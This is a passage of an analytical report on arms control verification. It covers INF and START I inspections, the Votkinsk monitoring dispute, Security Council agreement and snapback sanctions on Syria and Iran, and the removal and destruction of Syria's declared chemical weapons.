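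Inspectors could not open up the missiles, and only their escorts could take photographs. These rules let inspectors count missiles while learning little else, which eased the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors also had no right to search sites that had never been on the list, so each side relied on satellites and spies to monitor those.

### The gate at Votkinsk

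The treaty also banned production, but the ban was hard to verify at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, near the Urals. The plant had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars.

Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived outside the plant. They could patrol its perimeter but never enter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Anything big enough to be an SS-20 had to leave through a single gate, where the inspectors weighed and measured it. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside. They later added an X-ray machine, CargoScan, that could image a missile inside its railcar.

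The United States had no comparable plant, so for reciprocity it let Soviet inspectors monitor a factory at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner to measure vehicles. The Soviets at Magna had four cameras and a long striped pole, a simple tool that could be adequate because missiles are so large.

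Missiles already in the field needed a different check. The Soviet Union converted some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and American negotiators worried that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might hold an SS-20. The SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 three, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how a team measured both types through their canisters in the summer of 1989, while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings.

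Inspectors at a converted base compared each canister's reading with this benchmark and accepted the missile as legal if the reading was within 50 percent. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings. The 50 percent margin was enough because the detector only had to tell one warhead from three, which it did without exposing how the warhead worked. Sandia Lab News reports that the United States later used the same equipment for START I and New START.

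### One SS-20, from the list to the scrap heap

A missile from Postavy would have gone through these steps:

1. The Soviet Union declared it in the 1987 list and again in the 1988 update.
2. American baseline inspectors counted the missiles at the base and compared the total with the list.
3. At least 30 days before destroying it, the Soviets told the Americans where and when. They had to withdraw whole regiments at a time, and could first remove the nuclear device and the guidance system.
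4. At the Kapustin Yar test range, an American inspector recorded the missile's type and could look inside the canister to make sure.
5. The crew crushed the front section and blew up the missile in its canister. They then burned, crushed or blew up any large pieces that survived.
6. The American team leader and a Soviet official confirmed the destruction in writing. Within 48 hours the Soviets sent a formal notice, and only then did the missile count as eliminated.

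To destroy the launcher, workers cut its lifting mechanism in two and sawed at least 78 centimetres off the chassis behind the rear axle.

The treaty also allowed crews to burn the stages of a ballistic missile or slice a cruise missile lengthwise. Each side could put up to 15 disabled missiles on display, and an SS-20 and a Pershing II went to the Smithsonian in Washington. During the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, provided it collected no test data. The Soviets destroyed 72 SS-20s this way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules*.

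By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet figures below come from the official history of the American inspectors, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, and the American figures come from the Federation's *INF Elimination Inspections*.

| | Intermediate range | Shorter range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4 | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 | 1,846 |
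| United States | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles | 169 Pershing IA | 846 |

The United States sent 129 teams to watch the Soviet Union destroy its share of the missiles and launchers. The result is about as clear as any that arms control has produced on elimination, but it covers only missiles and launchers. Both governments kept the nuclear devices they removed from the warheads, and nobody inspected what they did with them.

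### Counting warheads under START I

START I applied these methods to weapons that both sides meant to keep, which made the counting harder. To verify a ceiling, inspectors have to know how many missiles there are, whereas under a total ban a single missile in the wrong place is a violation.

START I gave each side seven years from December 1994 to reduce its deployed long-range missiles and bombers to 1,600, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads. Up to 4,900 of those warheads could be on ballistic missiles. Satellite images show silos but not how many warheads a missile carries, so the negotiators assigned a number to each type of missile. Every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads and every American Minuteman III as three, unless the owner formally declared a lower number. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice up to ten times a year and look under its nose cone to check that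 it carried no more than its assigned number. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without studying them.

The rules for bombers were much cruder. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so the real arsenals could exceed the limit of 6,000 warheads. Other rules could overcount. Under the treaty text published by Equipo Nizkor, a launch canister counted as containing a missile from the time it left the factory until the missile was launched or removed. The negotiators accepted some inaccuracy in exchange for rules that inspectors could apply.

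Test flights provided another check. A missile under test radios back telemetry, which includes data on its acceleration and the release of its warheads. START I banned encrypting these signals, with a few exceptions, and required each side to hand over its recordings after every flight. The other side's engineers could then work out how much a new missile could lift and how many warheads it had released, and so check whether the number of warheads assigned to it was accurate.

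For most missiles, START I required destroying only the launcher. Crews blew up a silo to a depth of at least six metres or dug it out to eight, then left the hole open for 90 days so that satellites could see it. They cut bombers into pieces. The treaty also required the destruction of mobile missiles, with inspectors present, but it allowed many missiles from silos and submarines to go into storage. That made the START I cuts easier to reverse than the INF cuts.

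Each side had more than 10,000 warheads under these counting rules in 1990. By the deadline in December 2001, the United States had about 5,900 and Russia about 5,500. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet missiles, had none left. The two sides carried out more than a thousand inspections before the treaty expired in 2009.

### Disputes

Complaints under the INF Treaty went to the Special Verification Commission, which, like the joint commission under START I, worked by consensus. Much of the commissions' work was technical. For example, one START agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, does little more than update the specifications of the neutron detectors.

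*Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reviews the official American list of six Soviet INF violations and one probable one. Hafemeister is a physicist who worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times, although the treaty required the two to travel separately, and they changed the practice after the commission discussed it. They had also made errors in their data, which they corrected. Two SS-12 missiles were found at a base after they should have been removed. Hafemeister attributes most of this to sloppiness and says that none of the six violations mattered militarily. That seems right, since the Soviets themselves had reported the nearly 200 movements to the Americans.

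The dispute over CargoScan was more serious. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the Votkinsk plant, and Soviet officials, who objected to the X-ray procedures, would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to leave the railcar in a shed under American watch, but on 9 March the Soviets took it away and sent out two more without scans. James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures, and the scanner was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the meantime, the Americans still inspected all three railcars by hand and had the first canister opened, as the treaty allowed.

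The probable violation involved missiles missing from the Soviet declaration. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s, and Washington learned for the first time that the Soviet Union had given some to its allies. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 between them, about 4 percent of the number of missiles Moscow had declared. The Soviets replied that they had handed the missiles over before the treaty took effect, and none of the three countries was a party to it. The American government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. But Hafemeister points out that American negotiators had never asked about such missiles, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing IAs held by West Germany, which also numbered 72.

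Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the systems that verified the INF Treaty, START I and New START. The SS-23s complicate that judgement, because nobody caught the Soviet Union hiding them, and the United States found out only when one of Moscow's allies volunteered the information.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but the right to inspect lapsed in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. According to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), Russia began secretly developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, and started flight tests in 2008. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and declared a violation in 2014. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty, and in December 2018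 it refused to let American inspectors see the missile (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear*, 2018).

An exception in the INF Treaty let a country test sea-based or air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. This made tests easy to classify, but it also gave Russia a way to disguise them. Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, said that Russia used the exception to test the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested it to shorter distances from a mobile one.

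The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and the treaty ended six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Two former directors of the American inspection agency, writing in Defense One (2020), say that inspections did not fail. They are partly right, because inspections had already ended by then. But even the old inspections might have missed the 9M729, since they covered only sites on the 1988 lists.

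### Were the treaties a by-product of the Cold War's end?

Perhaps the two treaties worked because the Cold War was ending, and the inspectors watched reductions that would have happened anyway. Ford's review of American compliance reports since 1984 supports this. He finds that Moscow cheated on arms agreements when relations were tense, complied better as they improved in the late 1980s, and cheated again as they worsened in the 2000s. Ford was a senior State Department official whose government had just left the INF Treaty, so he had a reason to stress Russian cheating, but the pattern does not depend on the 9M729 missile alone. It also fits Downs and colleagues' argument that a collapsing Soviet Union may have given up less than it seemed to.

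Defenders of inspection can point out that distrust survived the thaw. The two governments specified how much of a truck to saw off, and they were still quarrelling over an X-ray machine four months after the Berlin Wall fell. START I ran to 280 pages because, as Hafemeister explains, the INF rules had left too much unclear. This persistent distrust does not show that the procedures caused anyone to comply, although the Votkinsk dispute suggests that they kept quarrels small. Because there was a second way to check the railcars, neither side had to choose between giving in and walking out.

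Poor relations alone cannot explain why Russia kept some arms control treaties and broke another. It finished its START I cuts in 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved and two years after a bitter dispute with NATO over Kosovo. Ford reports that it consistently complied with its treaties on long-range weapons up to 2020, including New START, which took effect in 2011 and again allowed inspections. In the same years, it was building the 9M729 in violation of the INF Treaty, which no longer had inspections. Inspection was not the only difference between the treaties, because Russia had openly wanted to end or change the INF Treaty since at least 2004 and had no such objection to limits on long-range weapons.

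New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Inspection seems to have helped both sides keep to these limits while they wanted the treaties, but it gave neither side a reason to stay in them.

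## Great-power agreement over Syria and Iran

Over Syria and Iran, the major powers acted together to constrain a third country, which Coe and Vaynman call collusion, rather than limiting each other as the two superpowers did in the missile treaties. Russia and China supported the demands on both governments but later shielded them from the consequences. It is therefore unclear whether great-power agreement produced the results or the powers agreed only because their interests temporarily matched.

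### Five weeks in 2013

By August 2013 Russia and China had vetoed three Security Council resolutions on the Syrian civil war, and the Council had passed none for more than a year. On 21 August rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. President Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". On 31 August he announced that he had decided to strike Syria but would ask Congress for approval first, and Congress looked likely to refuse. Britain's Parliament had already voted against taking part.

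On 9 September a reporter asked John Kerry, the American secretary of state, whether the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but said Assad was not about to do it. Within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, publicly urged Syria to accept, and Syria's foreign minister, who was in Moscow, welcomed the idea. The proposal was less improvised than it looked, because Obama and Putin had discussed something similar at a summit a few days before.

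Kerry and Lavrov agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September. It gave Syria one week to list its weapons and required inspectors on the ground by November and complete destruction by mid-2014, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Russia deal*. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council turned the framework into a schedule and moved the first inspections up to 1 October. The Security Council endorsed the schedule that evening in Resolution 2118, by 15 votes to none. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria, set up to oversee the work, traces the plan to the Geneva framework, which the United States and Russia wrote and the OPCW and Security Council adopted 13 days later.

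The United States and Russia wanted different things from the deal. Kerry told the Council that Washington had originally aimed to "degrade and deter" Syria's chemical capability, which air strikes might have done, whereas the resolution sought to eliminate it. Russia wanted to prevent an American attack on its ally. Lavrov also spoke of keeping chemical weapons away from extremists, a danger Russia had its own reasons to fear. The deal also suited Assad, because it made his government a partner the inspectors needed.

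The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) described the weapons as having become an enormous liability for Assad. They had become one only because the United States threatened to attack, and that threat also explains why Russia changed its position after two years of blocking pressure on Assad. But the threat alone would probably not have removed the chemicals. Syrian soldiers had to pack them and drive them to a port during a civil war, and Assad had to believe that he would survive giving them up. In the compliance inequality, the American threat made t, the chance of punishment for refusing, high, while Russian protection kept q, the chance of punishment after complying, low. Agreement between the two powers therefore helped cause the removal, although their interests coincided only because of the American threat.

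### Binding duties and an unspecified penalty

In Resolution 2118, the UN Security Council (2013) barred Syria from using, developing, producing, acquiring, keeping or transferring chemical weapons, and required it to comply with every part of the OPCW's schedule. Syria had to accept whichever inspectors the OPCW and the UN chose and give them immediate access to any site. The OPCW's director-general would report to the Council every month.

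The penalty was much vaguer. If Syria failed to comply, or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, the Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter", in the wording published by Rappler. Chapter VII allows the Council to order sanctions or authorise force, but the resolution named no specific measure. Imposing one would require a new resolution setting out details such as whose assets to freeze, and any permanent member could veto it.

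The two powers described this clause very differently at the meeting, which is recorded in the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013). Kerry said that in the event of non-compliance "the Council will impose measures". Lavrov said that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and allowed no automatic coercion, and that any violation would have to be "100 per cent proved". Lavrov was right that coercion was not automatic, because the clause on penalties was only a promise to hold another vote. Syria was still bound by its duties, because every UN member agrees in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

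### Russia's vetoes on Syria

Russia abandoned the agreement gradually. Reports of chlorine attacks began in spring 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left Syria. In March 2015 Russia voted in favour when the Council condemned the use of chlorine. That August the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team of UN and OPCW investigators with a one-year mandate to identify who was responsible. In 2016 the team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard agent.

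These findings met the condition in Resolution 2118. On 28 February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on people and organisations linked to the Syrian attacks. Nine members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed them. In April a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and Russia vetoed a resolution condemning it and demanding that Syria cooperate with investigators. On 24 October Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, two days before they blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun. It cast two more vetoes in November, the second against an extension of only 30 days, and the team ceased to exist. In April 2018, after an attack on the town of Douma, Russia vetoed a replacement team.

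Russia objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and relied on evidence that rebels had handled. The criticism is fair, but it does not explain the February veto, which came before the attack there. A better explanation is that Russia wanted to protect Assad, for whom its air force had been fighting since September 2015. It had the same aim in 2013, when it supported a disarmament plan that spared him an American strike. By 2017, protecting him meant blocking investigators whose findings could lead to sanctions.

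### How Russia and China came to sanction Iran

Agreement over Iran developed more slowly than agreement over Syria and lasted longer. In February 2006 Russia and China voted in the IAEA's Board to report Iran to the Security Council, the opposite of how they voted in September 2026. Over the next four years the Council passed several resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, four of which imposed sanctions.

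| Resolution | Date | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Main new demand or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Iran must suspend uranium enrichment |
| 1737 | December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Bans on sensitive nuclear and missile trade, asset freezes |
| 1747 | March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports |
| 1803 | March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Travel bans, wider trade restrictions |
| 1929 | June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Ban on selling Iran most heavy weapons, limits on its ballistic missiles |

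Russia and China backed each Security Council resolution on Iran after bargaining to limit the harm to their own interests. Russia was building Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr, and Resolution 1737 exempted that work. China bought about a tenth of its imported oil from Iran, and none of the resolutions banned the oil trade. Iran's actions also made it harder to argue for giving it more time. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a hidden enrichment plant near Qom, and Iran then backed away from a uranium swap that Russia had helped to design. The United States was trying to improve relations with Russia at the time, and it lifted sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter a few weeks before the vote on Resolution 1929.

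The six members of the P5+1 had different reasons for negotiating with Iran. The United States wanted to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb, from two or three months to at least a year, without fighting another war. Britain, France and Germany had opened talks in 2003, just after the invasion of Iraq had divided them, and wanted to show that diplomacy could work. France often demanded the strictest terms. Russia did not want a nuclear-armed state near its southern border, but it probably feared an American attack on Iran more, and it hoped to sell Iran more reactors and weapons. China wanted reliable oil and an end to penalties on its companies. All six opposed an Iranian bomb and none was eager for a war, so a deal was possible.

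The great-power agreement over Iran was sturdier than the one over Syria. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States and Europe imposed sanctions, yet Russian diplomats kept negotiating alongside the Americans for another sixteen months. Great powers can therefore cooperate on such matters even when they are on bad terms. In this case, their shared interests over Iran seem to have been enough.

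The agreement's effect on Iran's decisions is harder to show. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges at the end of 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013, although the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) judges that sanctions slowed the programme. The most damaging measures, against Iran's oil and banks, came from the United States and the European Union in 2012. Russia and China would not have voted for those measures, but the UN resolutions they had backed made them easier to justify. The preamble of Resolution 1929 noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work, and Western governments cited that link when they targeted Iran's oil industry.

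### Resolution 2231 and the reversed veto

The JCPOA was a political arrangement rather than a signed treaty. Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, gave it legal effects. It provided for the earlier UN sanctions to end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first agreed steps, and they ended on 16 January 2016. If nothing went wrong, the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

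In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council (2015) "endorses" the JCPOA and "urges" its full implementation, which is softer language than the commands it gave Syria in Resolution 2118. But the penalty was far firmer. Western governments worried that once they gave up the UN sanctions, a Russian or Chinese veto would stop them from ever getting them back. The negotiators therefore created the snapback, which made the Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief instead of on whether to restore the sanctions.

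| Step | Rule | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A participant in the JCPOA notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" | Britain, France and Germany did so on 28 August |
| 2 | A 30-day period begins. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's president must | South Korea, as president, put one to a vote on 19 September |
| 3 | The relief continues only if the resolution gets nine votes and no veto | Four in favour, nine against, two abstentions |
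| 4 | If no such resolution passes within 30 days, the old sanctions return without a further vote | They returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time |

If 14 of the Security Council's 15 members want sanctions on a state and Russia does not, Russia can normally protect that state with its veto. Snapback removes that protection because the other permanent members can veto the sanctions relief. Even a single accuser could restore the sanctions against the wishes of the other 14, provided that it was both a permanent member and a participant in the deal. Russia and China accepted this for a limited period and for one country. The first vote in 2025 did not depend on a veto, because the relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, as CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025) reported.

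Snapback had two weaknesses. It restored all the old sanctions at once, which was too severe for a small breach, and it depended on agreement about who could use it. In August 2020, two years after leaving the JCPOA, the United States tried to trigger it. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States argued that Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant and therefore gave it a "fixed right" to do so. The remaining members of the deal and the Security Council's president disagreed. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, declined to act while the matter was uncertain, and no UN sanctions came back into force.

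### The 2025 snapback and its current effect

Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim because they had never left the deal, but they had little time. Their power to trigger snapback would expire on 18 October 2025, and Russia would take over the Council's presidency at the start of that month. They offered to hold off if Iran restored contact with inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed negotiations. On 9 September, during the 30 days, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear sites, including those Israel and the United States had bombed in June.

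This is some evidence that the threat of snapback had an effect, but Iran did not do enough to satisfy the Europeans. France told the Council that Iran had not disclosed the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the relief for six months, but lost the vote by the same margin as the week before. After the sanctions returned, the Europeans could no longer bargain with the threat of restoring them.

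Russia, China and Iran have never accepted the result. In a joint letter published by the United Nations (2025), they argued that the three European governments had stopped keeping their own commitments and had not exhausted the JCPOA's dispute procedure, so they had no standing to invoke snapback. The objection has some basis, because in 2023 the Europeans kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift. But Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant give notice, and the mechanism would be of little use if accused states could block it by disputing the accuser's record.

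In practice, the Council's majority and UN officials decided whether a snapback was valid. In 2020 they refused to recognize the American attempt at snapback. In 2025 the UN reissued its list of sanctioned Iranian people and companies the day after snapback, and the European Union restored its own sanctions (Iran Watch, 2025).

As of December 2026, most Council members regard the sanctions as legally in force, but Russia and China regard them as void. The sanctions include asset freezes, a ban on arms deals and penalties for developing ballistic missiles, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). VOA reports that the United States accuses Russia of breaking them by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026.

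UN monitoring of the sanctions has barely functioned. Snapback restored a panel of experts to investigate violations, and Guterres proposed its members. But the Council has to approve them by consensus, so the panel never started work, as Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The committee that oversees the sanctions has no expiry date, but the Council cannot agree on who should chair it. The dispute also delayed the choice of leaders for the Council's other committees, and by August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to Massoud (2026) in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

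Russia and China cannot stop the Council from discussing Iran, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. *Iran* (2026), by the independent group Security Council Report, describes three meetings between March and July that went ahead over their objections, each approved by 11 votes to two. The Council met again on 7 December. Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, reports in *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026) that an Iranian envoy afterwards thanked Russia and China for opposing the meeting and repeated that Resolution 2231 had expired.

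The 2015 negotiators removed the veto from only one decision, the return of sanctions. Appointing experts and renewing their panel stayed under the ordinary rules, so a Council member protecting Iran can still block both. On the eve of snapback, the analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge its success by whether Washington and the Europeans recreated the expert panel. By that standard, snapback has failed so far. The United States is now seeking a monitoring body outside the Council's control, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Governments set up a similar body for North Korea after Russia vetoed that country's panel in 2024.

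Snapback has not visibly changed Iran's behaviour either. The IAEA could not account for Iran's enriched uranium before the sanctions returned and still cannot. But two rounds of air strikes, one before snapback and one after, probably mattered more to Iran than anything the Council did, so the case is weak evidence about what UN sanctions could achieve in calmer conditions.

### Quick removal and long monitoring

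Great powers seem to need only a brief agreement to remove weapons quickly. In Syria, Russia and the United States had to cooperate for about nine months, from the framework to the last shipment in June 2014. No later veto could return the chemicals that had left by then to Assad. Ongoing monitoring gives a dissatisfied power many more chances to withdraw its support. Russia ended the mandate of the investigators in Syria after just over two years, and the revived panel on Iran never met.

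The powers sometimes cooperate for longer. They worked together on Iran for nine years before the JCPOA, and the North Korea panel lasted 15. How often a task needs their renewed consent may matter more than how long it takes. The Council had to renew the mandates of the Syrian investigators and both expert panels regularly. IAEA and OPCW inspectors work under treaties that do not expire, and no single government can end their mandate with a veto, although the inspected state can still shut them out. In June 2018, after Russia had closed down the Syrian investigation, the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Russia voted against but had no veto. However, the OPCW cannot impose UN sanctions, so those still depended on the Council.

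## Removing Syria's declared chemical weapons

In September 2013, Russia and the United States drew up a plan to rid Syria of chemical weapons in about nine months, during a civil war. Inspectors and a small fleet of foreign ships removed everything Syria had declared. In 2026, other inspectors working with a new Syrian government were still finding weapons that the old one had never declared.

### From the list to the port

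Syria gave the OPCW a first list of its chemical weapons within a week of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a team reached Damascus at the start of October. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), a review by an outside consultant for the OPCW, reports that part of the team helped Syrian officials write their formal declaration. The declaration covered 41 facilities at 23 sites, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and about 1,230 empty munitions. Only about 20 tonnes was finished mustard agent. Most of the rest was ingredients, including 581 tonnes of DF, a chemical the army made into sarin shortly before use.

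The first job was to stop Syria from making or loading any more chemical weapons. Syrian workers wrecked the mixing and filling equipment with cutting torches, grinders and heavy vehicles while inspectors watched, and finished on 31 October, a day early. The inspectors had reached 21 of the 23 sites. The other two were too dangerous to visit, and Syria said it had moved the equipment from those two to places the inspectors visited.

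The chemicals themselves were harder to deal with. Nobody wanted to build a destruction plant in a war zone. The United States asked Albania to host the work, but Albania refused after street protests. The OPCW therefore decided to ship the chemicals out by sea. Syrian crews had to pack them and drive them to the port of Latakia, partly along roads that rebels contested. Russia supplied armoured trucks, the United States supplied loading equipment and satellite trackers, and China supplied cameras and ambulances.

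A Danish ship took on the first load on 7 January 2014, a week after the deadline for removing the most dangerous chemicals. By early February, the deadline for removing everything, only about 5 percent had left. Syria blamed the fighting and asked for armoured container covers and devices to jam roadside bombs. American officials called these demands a pretext for stalling. Syria then accepted a new deadline of 27 April and had shipped about 92 percent by that date. It said fighting had cut off the last site, near Damascus. The remaining chemicals left Latakia on 23 June.

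| Task | Deadline | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Disable production, mixing and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | 31 October 2013 |
| Ship out all the chemicals bound for destruction abroad | 5 February 2014 (31 December 2013 for the most dangerous) | 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy the mustard agent and the main sarin ingredient | 31 March 2014 | 18 August 2014 |
| Destroy all other declared chemicals | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |
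| Destroy the production facilities | 15 March 2014 | 2018 |

### Neutralisation at sea and destruction abroad

Two cargo ships, one Danish and one Norwegian, carried the chemicals. Trapp lists escort vessels from China, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom, an unusual group to be protecting the same cargo a few months after Russia annexed Crimea. In early July, at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, the Danish ship transferred the mustard agent and DF, about 600 tonnes in total, to the *Cape Ray*, an American government cargo ship.

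The *Cape Ray* carried two portable treatment units below deck. These broke the chemicals down by mixing them with water and other reagents in a sealed reactor. The resulting liquid waste was still hazardous but could no longer be used as a weapon. The crew finished in six weeks. A German plant treated the waste from the mustard agent. Commercial plants in Britain, Finland and Texas burned or treated the other chemicals and the remaining waste. The last chemical, hydrogen fluoride, took until January 2016 to destroy, partly because its cylinders had corroded.

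Syria destroyed its isopropanol, an ordinary alcohol also needed to make sarin, inside the country. It could easily have bought more, so removing the DF was much more important.

### Why the removal worked

Trapp credits the staff's dedication and improvisation, strong leadership, the partnership with the UN and steady political backing for the removal's success. His sources had worked for the OPCW, and 54 answered a questionnaire and 33 gave interviews. They were well placed to describe the work, but they may have overrated their own part in it and known less about why Syria cooperated.

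Trapp's account gives a good deal of evidence that outside help was important. The Convention normally requires the owner of chemical weapons to destroy them at its own expense and forbids it to transfer them to anyone else. Resolution 2118 made an exception that let other countries take Syria's chemicals. Thirty states and the European Union paid into the OPCW's trust funds for Syria. The fund for destroying the weapons had received just over €50 million by September 2015. Other states provided ships, port space and treatment plants directly. The OPCW could not have done this alone. Trapp writes that sixteen years of routine inspections had left it with a culture unsuited to emergencies, although it had begun planning for Syria in 2012.

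Shared logistics also kept the operation small inside Syria, where it was most at risk. Teams went in only when they had work to do, and all their members were volunteers. UN security staff assessed the risks, and a UN office handled supplies after the joint mission closed in September 2014.

Taking the chemicals abroad probably saved years. Libya tried to destroy its mustard agent at home and took six years to begin. Syria declared over fifty times that weight of chemicals, and all of it had left the country nine months after the plan was agreed. The choice of method cannot explain the whole difference, because Syria faced a threat of air strikes and Libya faced none during those years. But shipping the chemicals out left no need for a destruction plant on Syrian soil, which a reluctant government could have delayed at every stage of construction.

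It is less clear how much the deadlines helped. Trapp treats them mainly as a strain, because they forced the OPCW to find solutions "on the run", and Syria missed nearly all of them. They did, however, give other governments a date to cite. Cumulative shipments rose from about 5 percent of the total to 92 percent in the twelve weeks after the February deadline passed, which suggests Syria could have moved faster all along.

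Trapp says the mission's immediate aim of keeping the chemicals out of the war, together with the time pressure, also created a risk that verification would fall short of normal standards. In a few cases inspectors relied on remote monitoring and recorded data instead of staying to watch. He is still confident that the destruction itself was properly verified. The greater difficulty was that routine inspection starts from what a state has declared. The team sent to check whether Syria's declaration was complete did not arrive until April 2014, when most of the chemicals were already at sea.

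### Chlorine, then sarin

By that month there were reports of chlorine attacks. In 2023 the OPCW concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Using chlorine as a weapon breaks the Convention, but it reveals little about the 2013 declaration. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that Syria could legally own for purifying water, so the army did not need a hidden stock.

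Sarin has no such civilian use. In April 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 and a chlorine attack there between them. All three came days before the attack on Khan Shaykhun. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out, the government must have either left some sarin out of its declaration or started making it again.

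Chemical evidence supports the first possibility. The joint UN and OPCW investigators compared samples from Khan Shaykhun with DF from the declared stock and found the same unusual impurities in both. They concluded that the DF used at Khan Shaykhun had very probably come from Syria's original stockpile. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the same chemists using the same process a few years later might have produced similar impurities.

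In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare everything it still had, and settle the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state, according to Newsday. This penalty was mild, whereas the United States had responded to Khan Shaykhun by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, and had struck again with Britain and France after Douma. Those strikes punished the use of chemical weapons but did not make Syria disclose what it had hidden.

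### The review of the declaration

The team that arrived in April 2014 began by tidying up Syria's data. It then visited sites, took samples and interviewed people who had run the programme, and found more and more inconsistencies in the declaration. By November 2020 the OPCW had issued 86 monthly reports and held more than 20 meetings with Syrian officials without resolving the inconsistencies, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020).

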